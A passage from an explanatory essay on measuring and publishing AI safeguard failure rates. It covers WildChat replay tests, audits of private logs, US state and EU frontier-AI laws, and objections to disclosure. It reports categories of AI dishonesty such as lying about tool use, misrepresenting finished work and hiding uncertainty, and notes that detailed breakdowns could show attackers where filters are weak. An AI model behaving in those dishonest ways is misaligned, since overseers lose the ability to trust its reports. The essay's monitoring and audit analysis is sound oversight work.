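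The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure connected with agent-like tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the article's average error of 3.6 for all eight dishonesty categories, which include these six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors may account for most of the 37. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The production rates also came from ChatGPT, not Codex, so the test does not show how well the method would work on real coding sessions.

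Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies rarely let them see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on dishonesty rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error on concealed uncertainty about tripled, presumably because a grader that sees only a confident answer often can't tell that the model had doubts.

Researchers can also use WildChat to compare companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and used an OpenAI model to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that the judge may favour other OpenAI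 models. They got almost the same order with a second judge, but it was OpenAI's o3, so the result doesn't rule out favouritism.

Anyone can replay WildChat, but only a company with private data can measure how much the results differ from its real failure rates. OpenAI's error of about three may not apply to Claude or Gemini, whose users and safeguards differ. Sheahan and Carroll ask AI companies to test public datasets against their own traffic and to support newer datasets that include long tasks and tool use. If each company published its error for the same dataset, outsiders would know how much to trust a replay of that company's next model.

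### Audits with access to private logs

An auditor who could work with the private logs could check a published rate much more precisely. The conversations would not have to leave the company. For example, the audit could work like this:

1. The auditor draws a random sample from the full log and records how much traffic each of the company's exclusions removes.
2. The company's grader labels the sample on the company's own computers.
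3. The auditor rereads every reply that the grader flagged, and adds 100 known failures that the company has not seen to find out how many the grader catches.
4. The auditor takes away only the totals and publishes them beside the company's figures.

At a measured rate of 70 per 100,000, a sample of a million turns would contain about 700 flagged replies, few enough for a small team to read. If the grader caught 80 of the 100 failures added to test it, its true catch rate for failures of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. The added failures would need to include subtle ones, or the audit would overstate how well the grader works.

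For privacy reasons, an auditor may have no right to read the conversations of users who withhold their data, but could still count the turns in them. Readers would then know whether the reported failure rate covers 90% of traffic or 40%, but not whether the unread part is more dangerous.

Removing names also doesn't make every conversation anonymous. Someone who describes a rare illness and a dispute at a small workplace may be recognisable from the story alone. Even totals can reveal something if a product has few customers and the report lists a single failure. The auditor can merge small groups before publishing, but this hides differences between products. For the most sensitive conversations, software could do the grading and release only a count, but then nobody could check the grading by reading the conversations.

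### What the law requires

As of December 2026, three US states have laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. None of these laws requires developers to measure or publish how often their safeguards fail. The EU's rules don't appear to require this either, although they call for more detailed risk assessments.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for incident reports | Failure rate required |
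|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | 2 or 5 days for some serious incidents | Apparently not |

The state laws are similar. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's public collection of AI legislation, is typical. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The summaries could include a failure rate, but the law doesn't require one.

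The transparency and reporting sections of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follow the same approach. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act allows for rulemaking, so regulators may be able to add more specific requirements later.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They therefore leave out most of the failures that a typical-use rate measures best. An agent could make thousands of small unwanted purchases, or a chatbot could respond badly to many people in distress, without any single incident coming near either threshold.

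The incident reports won't supply a rate either. State agencies must produce yearly summaries of the serious incidents they have reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries don't have to include how much people used the models. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate would fall by a third, but readers would see only that incidents doubled.

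Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law was signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Large developers must publish frameworks and hire an auditor every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of public documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, but it can't make payment depend on the result.

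The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. An auditor could conclude that a developer had followed every procedure without measuring how often any safeguard fails. However, the access rules are close to what an audit of private logs would need, so Illinois could extend the audits to cover failure rates.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against attack, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026.

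The code comes closer than the state laws to requiring a measured rate. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to define an acceptable level of systemic risk, estimate each risk, and monitor models after release. A failure rate from real traffic would be useful evidence for those estimates, but the code does not appear to require one. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company sends the detailed results to regulators in a report before it puts the model on the market. The public therefore might not see a rate even if the company calculated one.

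In the United States, a large developer could legally bind itself to publishing a failure rate. All three state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if a company promised in its framework to publish a failure rate for its biological safeguards every quarter, the state could penalise it for stopping. In New York and Illinois, a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Few frameworks are that specific. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found a median score of 18%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often left important decisions to the company. They concluded that the frameworks are currently more useful to companies for improving their own practices than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

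### Objections to publishing the rates

A detailed report might help attackers, and OpenAI withheld some information about GPT-5.6's safeguards from the public card for this reason. An average failure rate helps them little, because knowing that 70 of every 100,000 replies break a rule doesn't reveal how to get such a reply. A breakdown by language, product and type of request could help them more, because it might show that a filter works badly in Portuguese or in one company's app.

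Developers can avoid most of this danger by publishing broad rates, sharing the breakdown only with auditors and regulators, and describing weaknesses only after fixing them. The state laws already have a suitable rule for redactions. A developer may redact a report to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The objection remains persuasive for biological and cybersecurity safeguards, where a single successful attack could do great harm. For those, a developer might publish only a range for the effort an attack requires.

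Publishing a failure rate gives companies a reason to make that rate look low. Suppose two companies' models each fail 10 times per 100,000 turns. One company's grader catches 80% of the failures and the other's catches 40%, with no false alarms from either. The companies would report rates of 8 and 4 per 100,000, so the one with the worse grader would appear twice as safe. A company could also narrow its definition of a failure, or enlarge the denominator by counting short automated messages as turns.

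Several entries on the form are meant to reveal these tricks. Readers could spot the weaker grader from the entry for grader accuracy, and a change in the definition or exposure unit from the entries for those. A company with a good reason to change its definition should report the rate under both the old and new definitions for at least one period. If the old definition gives 70 and the new one gives 40 on the same traffic, readers will know that the model did not improve. An auditor would still have to check the entries, because a company willing to manipulate the rate could also misreport its grader's accuracy.

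A failure rate of 0.07% looks negligible, but a service that handled a billion turns a day would produce 700,000 failures daily at that rate. Publishing the expected number of failures beside the percentage would show this, but it could also make the problem look worse than it is, since many of the 700,000 might be mildly explicit stories that harm nobody. The company should therefore break down failures by severity.

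That division doesn't solve the problem for catastrophic failures. A company could truthfully report no severe failures in a million turns, and a reader might conclude that its model couldn't help anyone build a weapon. The form should therefore give the upper limit from the rule of three and name the harms for which the company relies on other evidence.
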